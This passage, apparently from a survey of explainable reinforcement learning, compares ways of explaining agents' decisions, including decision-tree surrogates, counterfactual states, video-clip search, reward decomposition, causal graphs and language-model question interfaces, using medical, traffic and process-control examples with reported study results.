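| C | 30 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 940 |

PolicyExplainer would show A, B and C, which together account for 120 of the 140 listed states but only 6 per cent of the prescriptions. It would omit the condition that applies to nearly every patient.

Counting visits in recorded or simulated treatment would be closer to what a clinician means by "most frequent". It would also push rare conditions off the screen, so it would be better to show both counts and let the clinician sort by either.

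### Rules in words

Hayes and Shah had already produced rules of this kind as sentences in 2017. Their system describes each state with true-or-false features, and a classifier determines whether each one holds. For the invented patient, the features might be "virus count high", "virus count moderate" and "immune response weak".

If someone asks when the agent gives both drugs, the system gathers the states in which it does so and looks for a combination of features that describes them. The reply might be "when the virus count is high, or when it is moderate and the immune response is weak". For a "why not" question, the system compares states in which the agent takes one action with similar states in which it takes the other, and describes the difference.

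Hayes and Shah applied their algorithms to controllers that run on hand-written logic, tables of learned values or neural networks. Their method and PolicyExplainer's both work from states and the actions taken in them, so neither depends on how the policy was produced.

Hayes and Shah's method differs from a decision tree mainly in that a person defines terms such as "high" in advance, so the words mean something to the reader. But if "high" starts at 250 and the agent switches at 200, those terms can't state the rule exactly. A decision tree finds its own thresholds and can follow the agent more closely, but it may return a figure such as 187.4 that has no meaning in the clinic.

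The two methods also differ in how much they leave out. Hayes and Shah's answers give all the conditions for an action. Mishra and colleagues used this method as the text baseline in their comparison of charts with text, and expected it to produce long run-on sentences even for simple tasks. Six true-or-false features already allow 64 combinations. PolicyExplainer shortens the answer by dropping everything after the third rule. This is sensible for giving a general impression, but one of Hayes and Shah's aims was to help non-experts diagnose faults, and a fault could easily be in one of the dropped rules.

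### Generating counterfactual states

PolicyExplainer can only compare a patient with states on its list. Newer methods look for a counterfactual state, which is similar to the current one but would have led the agent to act differently. Some of these methods generate states that nobody has recorded. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations are still under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

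Most work on counterfactual explanations concerns classifiers, where the usual advice is to change as few features as possible, by as little as possible. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this approach does not suit an agent that acts over time, because two states can have similar features even if no sequence of actions leads from one to the other. The patient with V = 150 and I = 8 is numerically close to the one with I = 1, but her immune response might never fall that far.

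Gajcin therefore requires a counterfactual state to lead to a different action and to be reachable, recent, plausible and reasonably certain to follow. Even a state one step away is a poor explanation if that step depends on an unlikely accident. Her RACCER algorithms search for suitable states by trying out sequences of actions. In her user study, RACCER's counterfactuals helped people understand an agent better than a baseline method's did. She also tested semifactuals, which describe a change that would have made no difference ("more rain would not have increased the weight of the fruit"). Users rated semifactuals highly but did not understand the agent significantly better with them than with the baseline.

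*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations. It loses 100 points for each bike a station is short and 0.01 points for each bike the agent moves. Each state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

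GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to convert a state in which the agent takes one action into a realistic state in which it takes another. A second network learns to tell real states from generated ones, which pushes the first network to generate more realistic states. The method needs only a record of the agent's past behaviour.

The other three are versions of RACCER. They give priority to states that take few actions to reach, that the agent's policy would probably lead to, and that depend little on chance. The original builds a tree of possible action sequences. RACCER-Advance looks for what could change in the future, and RACCER-Rewind looks for what would have had to be different in the past. Both use an evolutionary algorithm to improve a population of 100 candidate sequences over 24 generations.

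Gajcin and colleagues tested all four on 100 states, chosen from 306 for their large gaps between the best and worst action. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of them:

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 50,000 seconds | Under a millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
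| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it met three conditions, including that no station held more bikes than it had room for. The RACCER methods were bound to do well, because they only visit states that the simulator can produce. GANterfactual-RL broke at least one condition in 18 per cent of its states. An operator given an explanation based on one of those states might waste time on a situation that cannot arise, or stop trusting the tool.

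The changes are also much larger than readers would expect from the word "similar". Even the original RACCER altered about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. A user can hardly tell which of 12 changes mattered. PolicyExplainer's nearest state could have the same problem, but the two rules beside it at least narrow the comparison to the features the tree tested.

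The comparison also did not cover true "why not" questions. There were so many possible actions that Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change in the agent's choice. Moving six bikes instead of five would qualify, but an operator could not learn from it why the agent had not sent bikes to another station.

A more serious drawback for medical use is that the RACCER methods need an environment that the program can reset to a chosen state and run repeatedly. Gajcin and colleagues had to modify the bike simulation to allow this. A hospital can't reset a patient, so it would need a simulator of the disease, and the explanations would be only as realistic as that simulator. The study included no users, so it doesn't show whether an operator would wait 35 seconds for an answer or benefit from it.

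### Using the readable policy itself

All these methods explain one program with another calculation, which raises an objection. If a decision tree copies the agent almost perfectly, a hospital could retire the neural network and use the tree to choose drugs, and the explanation would then always match the decision because both would come from the tree. It is also hard to see why a physician should trust an explanation from a tree that copies the agent too poorly to be trusted with patients.

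Many researchers have taken the first half of this argument seriously. Saulières lists 54 works that train a readable policy from the start, although eight of them had other aims. Saulières also lists 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an existing policy.

Bastani and colleagues' results suggest that readable policies can perform almost as well as the networks they come from, despite the usual objection that they perform worse. Their algorithm, VIPER, extracts a decision tree from a trained network in repeated rounds. In the first round, the network plays, and VIPER records each state with the network's action and fits a tree. In later rounds, the tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches, so the tree also learns what to do after its own mistakes. VIPER gives most weight to states with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values,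 and keeps the best tree at the end.

On the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) matched the network's perfect score. DAGGER, an earlier method that treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree scored 4,014, about 4 per cent below the network's 4,189.

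Readability suffers more. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees grow too deep for people to work through by hand, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. This is a bigger problem for "when" questions than for "why" questions. None of the trees in the Pong comparison was more than 16 tests deep, so a single "why" answer would be fairly short. But the 769-node tree has 385 leaves for three actions, so at least one action has 129 leaves or more, and nobody could take in a full answer to "when". Some of this length may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not balance size and performance optimally.

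The Pong tree also depended on readable features. The network played from images, but the tree used numbers for the position and speed of the ball and paddle, which someone first had to extract.

A computer can also check a tree for faults, which matters in safety-critical work. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall. The tree played perfectly, as the network had. A program for solving logical constraints then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not fail there, so the fault was introduced when the tree was extracted.

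This shows that a tree with the same score is not necessarily the same policy. It is also the best argument for using the tree, because Bastani and colleagues could inspect the fault, correct it by adding one test at the top of the tree, and prove that the repaired version never loses. Each check took under five seconds. They could not rule out other faults in the network. But such a proof requires exact equations for how the ball moves, and medicine has no comparable equations for a patient. Verifying a surrogate that only explains the network would not help either, because the unverified network would still make the decisions.

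Zhang and colleagues made their policy readable by reducing the number of decisions. They used records of 15,653 intensive-care stays and considered four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or both. Their program looks for moments when similar patients received different treatments, and it counts a treatment as an option only if at least 20 neighbouring patients received it. It groups these moments into decision regions and leaves all other decisions to normal practice. This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions, few enough to calculate the best policy exactly and show it in one chart, where a clinician can see all the situations in which the policy recommends each option.

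Zhang and colleagues estimated the policy's performance by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled its recommendations. Higher scores are better, and current practice scored −0.67, while policies trained on three definitions of reward scored between −0.48 and −0.30. The researchers warn that such estimates do not guarantee that a treatment strategy is effective or even safe, and that unrecorded differences between patients may have distorted them. The comparison is with clinicians, so it does not show how much worse, if at all, the 19-region policy performs than a neural network. The policy also ignores doses, which physicians have to choose.

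The chart made questionable recommendations easy to find. In two regions the policy tended to favour both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses of vasopressors. In one of these regions, clinicians may have limited fluids to avoid fluid build-up in the lungs. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to do badly whatever the treatment, so the program learned that treatment brought little benefit. The chart shows the recommendations, but people with clinical knowledge had to propose that explanation and ask whether anyone should follow them.

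## Computing answers from behaviour and expected consequences

PolicyExplainer's rules leave out later states and rewards, so a physician cannot learn from them what the agent will do at the next visit or what reward is expected. Several research groups have tried to provide this information by showing the agent's behaviour or by computing the consequences that favour one action over another.

### Searching recordings of the agent

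ASQ-IT answers questions with video clips. Before anyone asks a question, a program runs the agent many times in a simulator, saves every frame, and automatically labels each frame with the predicates that are true in it. In the motorway simulation, "lane 1" is true if the car's vertical position falls within a certain range, and "behind" is true if another car is ahead in the same lane.

The program turns the menu choices into a formula in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a notation for describing how things change over a sequence that ends. LTLf combines "and" (∧) and "not" (¬) with operators for time. X p means that p is true in the next frame, F p means that p is eventually true, and p U q means that p stays true until q is true.

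Suppose the user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and is behind a car throughout. The formula is

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

The first bracket describes the opening frame. The rest requires that, from the next frame on, the car stays behind another car until it reaches lane 4. Amitai and colleagues define "until" so that "behind" must still be true in the frame where the car reaches lane 4. The more common definition would let a clip end with no car ahead.

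To find matches, the program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that switches between a few conditions as it reads the frames. Three conditions are enough for this query: waiting for a possible start, following a possible clip, and match. Here it reads an invented recording of eight frames:

| Frame | Lane | Behind a car? | Condition after this frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Following |
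| 2 | 2 | No | Waiting |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Following |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Following |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | Following |
| 6 | 3 | Yes | Following |
| 7 | 4 | Yes | Match |
| 8 | 4 | No | Waiting (new search) |

The match at frame 7 marks the end of a clip. To find the start, the program runs a reversed automaton backwards from frame 7 and stops at the first frame where a match could start, which is frame 4. The user sees frames 4 to 7. Frame 3 is also a valid start, but the program reaches frame 4 first, so a clip can leave out the moments that led up to a manoeuvre.

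The program reads each recording at most twice, however complicated the query. Over ten test queries, the search took 0.19 seconds on average, and building the automaton took 1.16 seconds. The search can still handle a query for a drive from lane 1 to lane 4 and back, lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1), which the menus no longer offer.

ASQ-IT comes closer to answering "when" than either of the other two questions. The frog's actions are also predicates, so a user can retrieve clips that contain a downward hop and look for what the clips have in common.

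### What an empty result means

ASQ-IT can only show behaviour that is in its recordings. If a query returns nothing, the agent may never behave that way, or it may not have done so while the program was recording. Suppose a car swerves into a neighbouring car once in every 1,000 runs on average. A library of 500 independent runs has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such swerve. Even if 1,000 runs contain none, the true rate could be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

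A larger library reduces this problem but doesn't help with situations the simulator leaves out. If the simulator has no emergency vehicles, no recording will show how the car responds to one. The tool can also discard a genuine match, because Amitai and colleagues set a minimum and maximum clip length. They set these limits to remove long clips that fit the start and end of a query but contain a lot of unrelated driving.

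A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, since a single clip proves that the agent can behave that way in the simulator. This makes ASQ-IT better suited to finding faults than to showing that there are none.

### Watching the foil play out

Someone who asks why an agent didn't take another action may want to see what that action would have led to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) presents COViz, which shows two clips side by side, one of what followed the agent's choice in a given state and one of what would have followed the alternative action, or foil. *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) gives the action with the second-highest Q-value as an example of a foil.

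This shows what would happen if the agent acted differently. The 2023 version of the COViz paper acknowledges that it does not explicitly explain why the agent chose its action, so the viewer has to infer the agent's preferences from the two outcomes. If the chosen action leads to a slow drive in the right-hand lane and the foil to a fast one on the left, the agent may value the right-hand lane or a low speed.

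Chance makes the comparison harder. If another car happens to brake in only one clip, the foil can look dangerous for reasons unrelated to the action. Designers could reduce this risk by running both simulations many times and showing how often each outcome occurs, though viewers would then have more to take in than two clips.

A foil may also consist of several actions. A physician who asks "why not the protease inhibitor alone?" probably has a course of treatment in mind. A simulation that gives that drug once and then returns to the agent's policy would not test her plan. Van der Waa and colleagues' method handles this better. According to Saulières, Cooper and Bannay's *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it turns the user's question into an alternative policy and compares the sequences that the two policies produce.

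Continuous doses raise another difficulty because the agent has no short list of alternatives. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a framework for such cases, such as insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. The user or the program has to decide how different a dose must be to count as an alternative, since comparing two nearly identical doses would explain little.

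### Splitting a Q-value into reasons

Two clips show what happens but not how much the agent values it. Reward decomposition supplies the numbers. Most reward functions add up several parts, such as a benefit for less virus and a penalty for side effects, but the agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate, so that the agent learns a Q-value for each reward type c:

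Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, a program subtracts one set of values from the other, type by type, and draws the differences as bars. These invented figures compare both drugs with the protease inhibitor alone:

| Reward type | Both drugs | Protease inhibitor only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus control | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| Immune recovery | 9 | 5 | +4 |
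| Fewer hospital stays | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Side effects | −11 | −3 | −8 |
| Cost | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | +3 |

Some reward functions have more than ten parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the decisive bars. Here the disadvantages of both drugs add up to 9. The program adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed 9, which requires virus control and immune recovery (7 + 4 = 11). It also shows the side effects, which alone outweigh the 7 points for virus control, to explain why immune recovery is needed. The physician therefore sees three bars instead of five.

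The bars help with the disagreement described at the start, over whether the agent's forecast is wrong or its reward function is badly chosen. Suppose she thinks the penalty for side effects should be twice as large. The total for both drugs then falls to −2 and that for the protease inhibitor to 3, so her own choice has the higher total. But a bar of −11 could mean either many mild side effects or a few heavily penalized ones.

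*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) separates the expected amount of each outcome from the weight that the reward function gives it, so analysts can change the weights after training and see how the ranking of actions changes. However, the forecasts assume that the players still follow the strategy learned with the old weights. A physician who increased the penalty would have the same problem, because an agent trained with the heavier penalty might also treat the patient differently at later visits.

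*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits a Q-value by when the agent collects each reward, and also by type if the reward function has several parts. In the earlier three-step example with γ at 0.9, the return for both drugs splits into 2, 5.4 and 4.86, and the return for no drugs into 5, 0.9 and 0.81. A physician can see from these figures that the running total for both drugs overtakes the total for no drugs at the second step.

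This works only if the separate Q-values describe the same future. HRA, an earlier training method, calculates the Q-values for each reward type as if the agent will do whatever is best for that type. In a grid game, an agent trained with HRA stopped directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. It did not take the treasure because that would have ended the game, and its Q-values for gold included gold bars it could still fetch, though it never fetched them.

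Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, drQ, avoids this by calculating the value for every reward type on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value. They prove that the separate values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof does not extend to neural networks. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues adapt the idea to actor-critic algorithms, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. They aim to help developers find out why training goes wrong.

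Viewers can use the bars to answer "why" and "why not" questions, but the bars do not show what the agent will do to earn the rewards. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) make this criticism and pair reward decomposition with side-by-side clips, so viewers see both the values and the behaviour.

### Tracing an action to a goal

People also explain actions as steps towards a goal. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues generate such explanations from a graph of causes and effects. Their example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine quantities. Each arrow in the graph is labelled with an action. Building supply depots allows the agent to train more fighting units, which can attack and destroy enemy units and buildings.

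To answer "why build a supply depot?", a program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It shortens long chains by keeping only the immediate effect, the quantities just before the reward, and the reward itself. To answer "why not build barracks?", it compares the current situation with one in which building barracks would be the best action. The agent has one supply depot now and would have three in the alternative. The answer is that it is better to build a depot, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. It omits the two depot counts, which would tell the player roughly when to expect a change of plan.

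People have to draw the graph in advance. During training, the program saves the agent's experience and uses it to fit equations for how strongly each action affects each quantity. Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, 68.2 per cent in the taxi task, and 56.9 per cent for a simulated two-legged robot. The method cannot handle the robot's continuous actions accurately.

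In medicine, such a graph could provide the support knowledge that MYCIN's rules lacked. But the graph describes the world, not the agent, so the program can give a sensible reason for any action with a path to a reward, even when the agent chose that action because of a flaw in training. A physician could find the explanation convincing because the designers built the graph from the same medical knowledge she uses to judge it.

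### Best, worst and most likely futures

Saulières and colleagues ask what is likely to happen next if the agent follows its current policy, a question outside the usual three. They answer with a best-case, a worst-case and a most-probable scenario, each a fixed number of steps long.

Finding the exact best and worst cases becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If three chance events are possible at each step, there are 243 possible futures after five steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. The researchers therefore also use reinforcement learning to train the environment. A favourable environment learns to choose chance events that increase the agent's reward, and a hostile one learns to choose events that reduce it. For the most-probable scenario, the program picks the most likely event at each step.

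In one test, the agent has to cross a frozen lake, represented as a grid, without falling into holes. Because the ice is slippery, each move takes it in the intended direction or to either side, with a one-in-three chance of each. On a four-by-four lake, the hostile environment pushed the agent into a hole, while the favourable one took it to the goal by the shortest route. Any particular sequence of five slips has a probability of one in 243, so showing a worst case without its probability could easily frighten a user into rejecting a good policy.

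The more serious problem is that the hostile scenario, which is meant to show the worst case, may not do so. Saulières and colleagues compared each hostile scenario with 10,000 random runs from the same state, using the final reward and the agent's Q-value for its final state. On the small lake, no random run from any of the seven starting states scored lower than the hostile scenario. On an eight-by-eight lake, this was true of more than 75 per cent of 20 starting states, but 17 per cent of random runs across all 20 scored lower. This implies that about 86 per cent of random runs from the remaining four states scored lower than the hostile scenario.

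Saulières and colleagues attribute the weak results to a part of the lake that the agent had barely explored. The Q-values used in the comparison are also least reliable there, so the exact percentage is not very informative. The failure still matters, because safety reviewers most need a warning when the agent is in unfamiliar states.

On another map, where a good policy could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing. Saulières and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the policy was good. That conclusion is easy to accept on a small grid, where anyone can check the route, but in a larger task the hostile environment might fail because it had too little training. Failure to find a disaster therefore does not rule one out, and the same is true of an empty search in ASQ-IT.

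### Why the expected future is missing from a Q-value

It might seem possible to skip the simulations and read the agent's expectations from its Q-values. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that this cannot work in general. A Q-value adds up the rewards of an expected future and discards the events that produced them. Here are two invented futures for a patient who receives both drugs, with no discounting:

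| Expected future | Reward at visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Severe reaction, then recovery | −6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

A physician would want to know which of these to prepare for, but a Q-value of 6 fits both.

Yau and colleagues give the example of a fork in a path. The agent first goes up or down, which earns nothing, then makes a second choice that earns 2 or 1. The best total is 2 on either branch, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. The value of the starting point therefore doesn't show which branch the agent expects to take.

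The theorem covers tasks with more than one best policy, as in the fork, and is narrower than it sounds. Someone who has all the Q-values and knows where each action leads could follow the highest value at each step, and would need only the agent's rule for breaking ties. With a simulator, she could run the agent and watch.

Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows what the agent does now, whereas they want to know which future events its Q-values were based on during training. The two can differ. In one test, they trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past hands, and it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A simulation of the game would show the real odds but not the agent's mistaken estimate.

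Their remedy is to record the missing information as the agent learns. Beside each Q-value, the program keeps a belief map H(s, a), a count of how often the agent expects to visit each combination of state and action later on, with later visits discounted. After each step, it updates both in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1₍ₛ,ₐ₎ + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

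Here r is the reward just received, α sets the size of the adjustment, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. In the second line, 1₍ₛ,ₐ₎ replaces the reward and adds one visit to the current combination of state and action.

At the fork, the maps for "up" and "down" each contain one visit to the start and one to the better choice on that action's branch. Multiplying the visits by their rewards and adding the results gives 0 + 2 = 2 for both actions, so the maps agree with the Q-values even though they show different futures. Yau and colleagues prove that this agreement holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and each reward depends only on the state and action.

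Subtracting one map from another helps answer "why not?" questions. In a taxi example, the map for the foil, or alternative action, showed that the taxi would be stuck where it was. The maps grow quickly with the size of the task. A task with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 combinations, and storing a full map for each takes nine million entries in total. Neural networks can estimate the maps instead, but the proof no longer applies because the networks start from random values. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to make harmful corrections to the agent or, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable.

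### What each method needs

| Method | Question it helps with | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clip search | When | A simulator and predicates defined by an expert |
| Side-by-side outcomes | Why not | A simulator that can start from a chosen state |
| Reward decomposition | Why, why not | A reward function split into types before training |
| Causal model | Why, why not | A causal graph drawn by people, and experience saved during training |
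| Three scenarios | What happens next | Control over the simulator's chance events, and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state |
| Belief maps | Why, why not | Access to training |

A hospital that buys a finished agent can use the simulator-based methods without the supplier's training records, as long as it has a realistic simulator of the disease. Reward decomposition, causal models and belief maps require the supplier to have prepared for them before or during training.

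The hospital could partly make up for missing records by running the agent many times in the simulator and averaging each type of reward. This would estimate the rewards the policy earns there, but not the rewards the agent's Q-values had predicted. After an accident, an investigator may need both, because a gap between them would suggest that the agent's predictions were wrong.

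## Asking in ordinary language: tests of language-model interfaces

A physician who wants to use these methods has to know which one fits her question. Rules, side-by-side clips and reward bars also come from different programs with different controls. Several research groups have therefore put a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, between the user and the explanation methods. If she types "Why not the protease inhibitor alone until the next visit?", the language model classifies this as a "why not" question, fills in the patient's state, the foil and the time period, and calls a program that simulates the foil. It then describes the resulting chart in a few sentences.

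The language model can mislead the physician even when the explanation method works perfectly, because it determines what the program computes and what she reads about the result. It does not choose the drugs or compute the comparison itself.

### TalkToAgent and the water tanks

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a system and tested it in simulation on a standard process-control problem. Two pumps feed four connected tanks, and the two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones. A reinforcement learning agent sets the pump voltages to keep the lower tanks at target levels. Correcting one tank can disturb the other because the pumped water is shared among several tanks. The reward falls with the squared difference between each lower tank's level and its target, and abrupt voltage changes incur a small penalty.

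The system has five components, each a copy of GPT-4.1 with its own instructions:

- The coordinator reads the question, picks a tool and fills in its settings.
- The coder writes a program when a question calls for an alternative policy or for the reward to be split into parts.
- The evaluator checks whether an alternative policy behaves as the user asked.
- The debugger reads error messages and advises the coder.
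- The explainer describes the charts, using a description of the tanks that it receives in advance.

Together they handle five types of question about a particular moment:

| Question | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | Score each feature's contribution to the pump voltages |
| What does the agent expect to achieve? | Simulate the future and split the reward by type and by time |
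| Why not these voltages? | Hold the pumps at those voltages for a chosen period |
| Why not act more cautiously, more boldly or the opposite way? | Smooth, exaggerate or reverse the agent's actions |
| Why not use a different policy, such as switching the pumps between two settings? | Run new code for that policy |

The last three let the user name a foil that lasts for many steps, which PolicyExplainer's drag from one swatch to another cannot do. They also leave more for the language model to decide. If an operator asks for "more conservative" control, the system changes the agent's voltages aₜ into new ones aₜ′:

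aₜ′ = aₜ₋₁′ + α(aₜ − aₜ₋₁′)

An α of 1 leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, and smaller values make the pump respond more slowly. Suppose the agent raises a pump from 2 to 6 volts. In the first step, the cautious version goes to 5.6 volts with α at 0.9, but only to 2.4 with α at 0.1. Both count as conservative, since the system only requires a number between 0 and 1. The answer could therefore depend on a number the operator may never have thought about.

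### Did the system understand the question?

Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions, 20 for each type except alternative policies, which had ten. Over ten runs, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5 per cent of the time when its instructions included worked examples and 96.6 per cent when they didn't. It also filled in the tools' settings correctly every time. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model they tried, chose the right tool 88.7 per cent of the time with examples and 85.0 per cent without.

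Most of the mistakes involved questions about behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which could equally be a request for fixed voltages or for a new policy. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a better model can't remove the ambiguity from a question with two meanings. The questions also came from people who knew what the tools could do, and a plant operator who doesn't would probably ask vaguer ones.

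Writing code for alternative policies caused more trouble. Kim and colleagues tested ten requests, allowed ten attempts at each, and repeated the test seven times. Many errors were ordinary programming faults, such as lists of the wrong length or calls to functions that did not exist. These are fairly harmless because the program stops. Code that runs but carries out the wrong policy is more dangerous. In one case, the evaluator caught code that did not always run the pump at full voltage when the first tank was low, as it should have. Adding the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. However, the evaluator is itself a language model, and a wrong policy that it approved would apparently have counted as a success.

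No users took part, and Kim and colleagues judged the written answers only by looking at examples. In one example, the level in the first tank briefly moves the wrong way after a change of target, and the question was whether doing the opposite of the agent's actions would prevent this. In the main text, the researchers report that it relieved the problem in the first tank at once but made it worse in the second. According to the language model's answer, printed in the supplement, the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilizes both tanks. Both accounts agree that control gets worse overall, but they seem to disagree about the first tank, which the question was about.

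### Menus and free text in a planning task

The best comparison of a language-model interface with a fixed one comes from automated planning. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a set of goals. It has no learned policy, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people recruited online to plan a family's afternoon. The 19 possible activities were each worth one to three points, and there was too little time for all of them. Participants chose which activities the plan had to include, and the planner reported whether such a plan existed. They could then ask why an activity was missing, whether it could be added, or what they would have to give up for it. The answers came from a program that finds the smallest sets of activities that cannot all fit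 together. For example, if dinner and a sports match clash, the answer to "How can I find time to cook dinner?" is to cancel the match.

One group picked questions from a fixed list and read answers built from templates. The other typed their own questions or clicked on suggested ones, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated the questions and worded the answers. Everyone had 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for a high score.

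| Average per participant, unless stated | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Minutes spent | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants with the language model gave significantly higher ratings on two questions about how much the explanations had helped them. They also asked half as many questions, partly because a single question such as "Can I add any other activity?" made the program check every remaining activity. Their 11.4 questions produced the equivalent of 41.7 queries. The language model therefore saved people effort, but there is no good evidence that it helped them make better plans.

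In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign of the interface's potential. Keen participants may both ask more and plan better, though that would not easily explain why the template group showed no link. The researchers kept only people who had finished the study and used the explanations at least once, so the results exclude anyone who gave up on either interface.

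In a pilot study, lay users had struggled to think of questions, so the designers added a component that suggests some. Participants took 61.7 per cent of their questions from these suggestions, even though the program could handle free text. ASQ-IT's designers, by contrast, had replaced free text with menus because people's questions were too vague for their program.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. This test is more realistic than TalkToAgent's because the questions came from users. It may still overstate how well the model translates typed questions, because the other questions were suggestions the model had written. If all nine failures were typed questions, which made up about 38 per cent of the total, the model failed on nearly a quarter of those. Sometimes it asked for unnecessary clarification.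 At other times it treated a new question as a follow-up and answered without running the explanation program, which is worse because the user gets an answer that isn't based on any new computation.

### Did the system describe the result correctly?

Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the language model's answers described the conflicts correctly. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found such errors when they extended Hayes and Shah's text rules in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They tried three language models for turning recorded data into text, and all three left out some of the information and presented the rest with flaws. In their final system, a language model only translates the question into a database query. A separate program finds the most frequent conditions, and a fixed template puts them into words.

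In one test by Terra and colleagues, the agent tilts mobile-phone antennas. If a user asks when the agent will tilt an antenna upwards, the system lists conditions such as interference below medium and throughput low, with a percentage for each combination. The list is tedious to read, but every phrase corresponds to a known range of values, so they could turn the text back into rules and compare the rules' choices with the agent's. In the antenna task, the best version matched the agent's choices about 80 per cent of the time. In a simulated moon landing, a simpler version that called each feature only "high" or "low" matched about 41 per cent. They report no accuracy figure for the database queries and no user study.

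Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, let the language model write freely but gave it less room to invent reasons. They fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour, took the path of tests leading to the action, and asked the language model to explain the action from that path. They tested the method on agents with hand-written policies so that they would know the true reasons for each action. In a simulated rescue, an engineer agent cleared rubble and a medic agent treated victims. In one version, both prioritised exploring the rooms over their other work.

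For this version, the researchers checked 20 cases in which an agent was pursuing a long-term goal, ten from the engineer and ten from the medic. GPT-4's explanations identified the exploring strategy in 90 per cent of cases but the particular goal in only 25 per cent. When the researchers replaced the tree path with a record of states and actions, the figures fell to 40 and 5 per cent. In their user study, the explanations helped people predict the agent's next actions, but lay participants struggled to spot invented facts, so an interface can't rely on its readers to catch such errors from the text alone.

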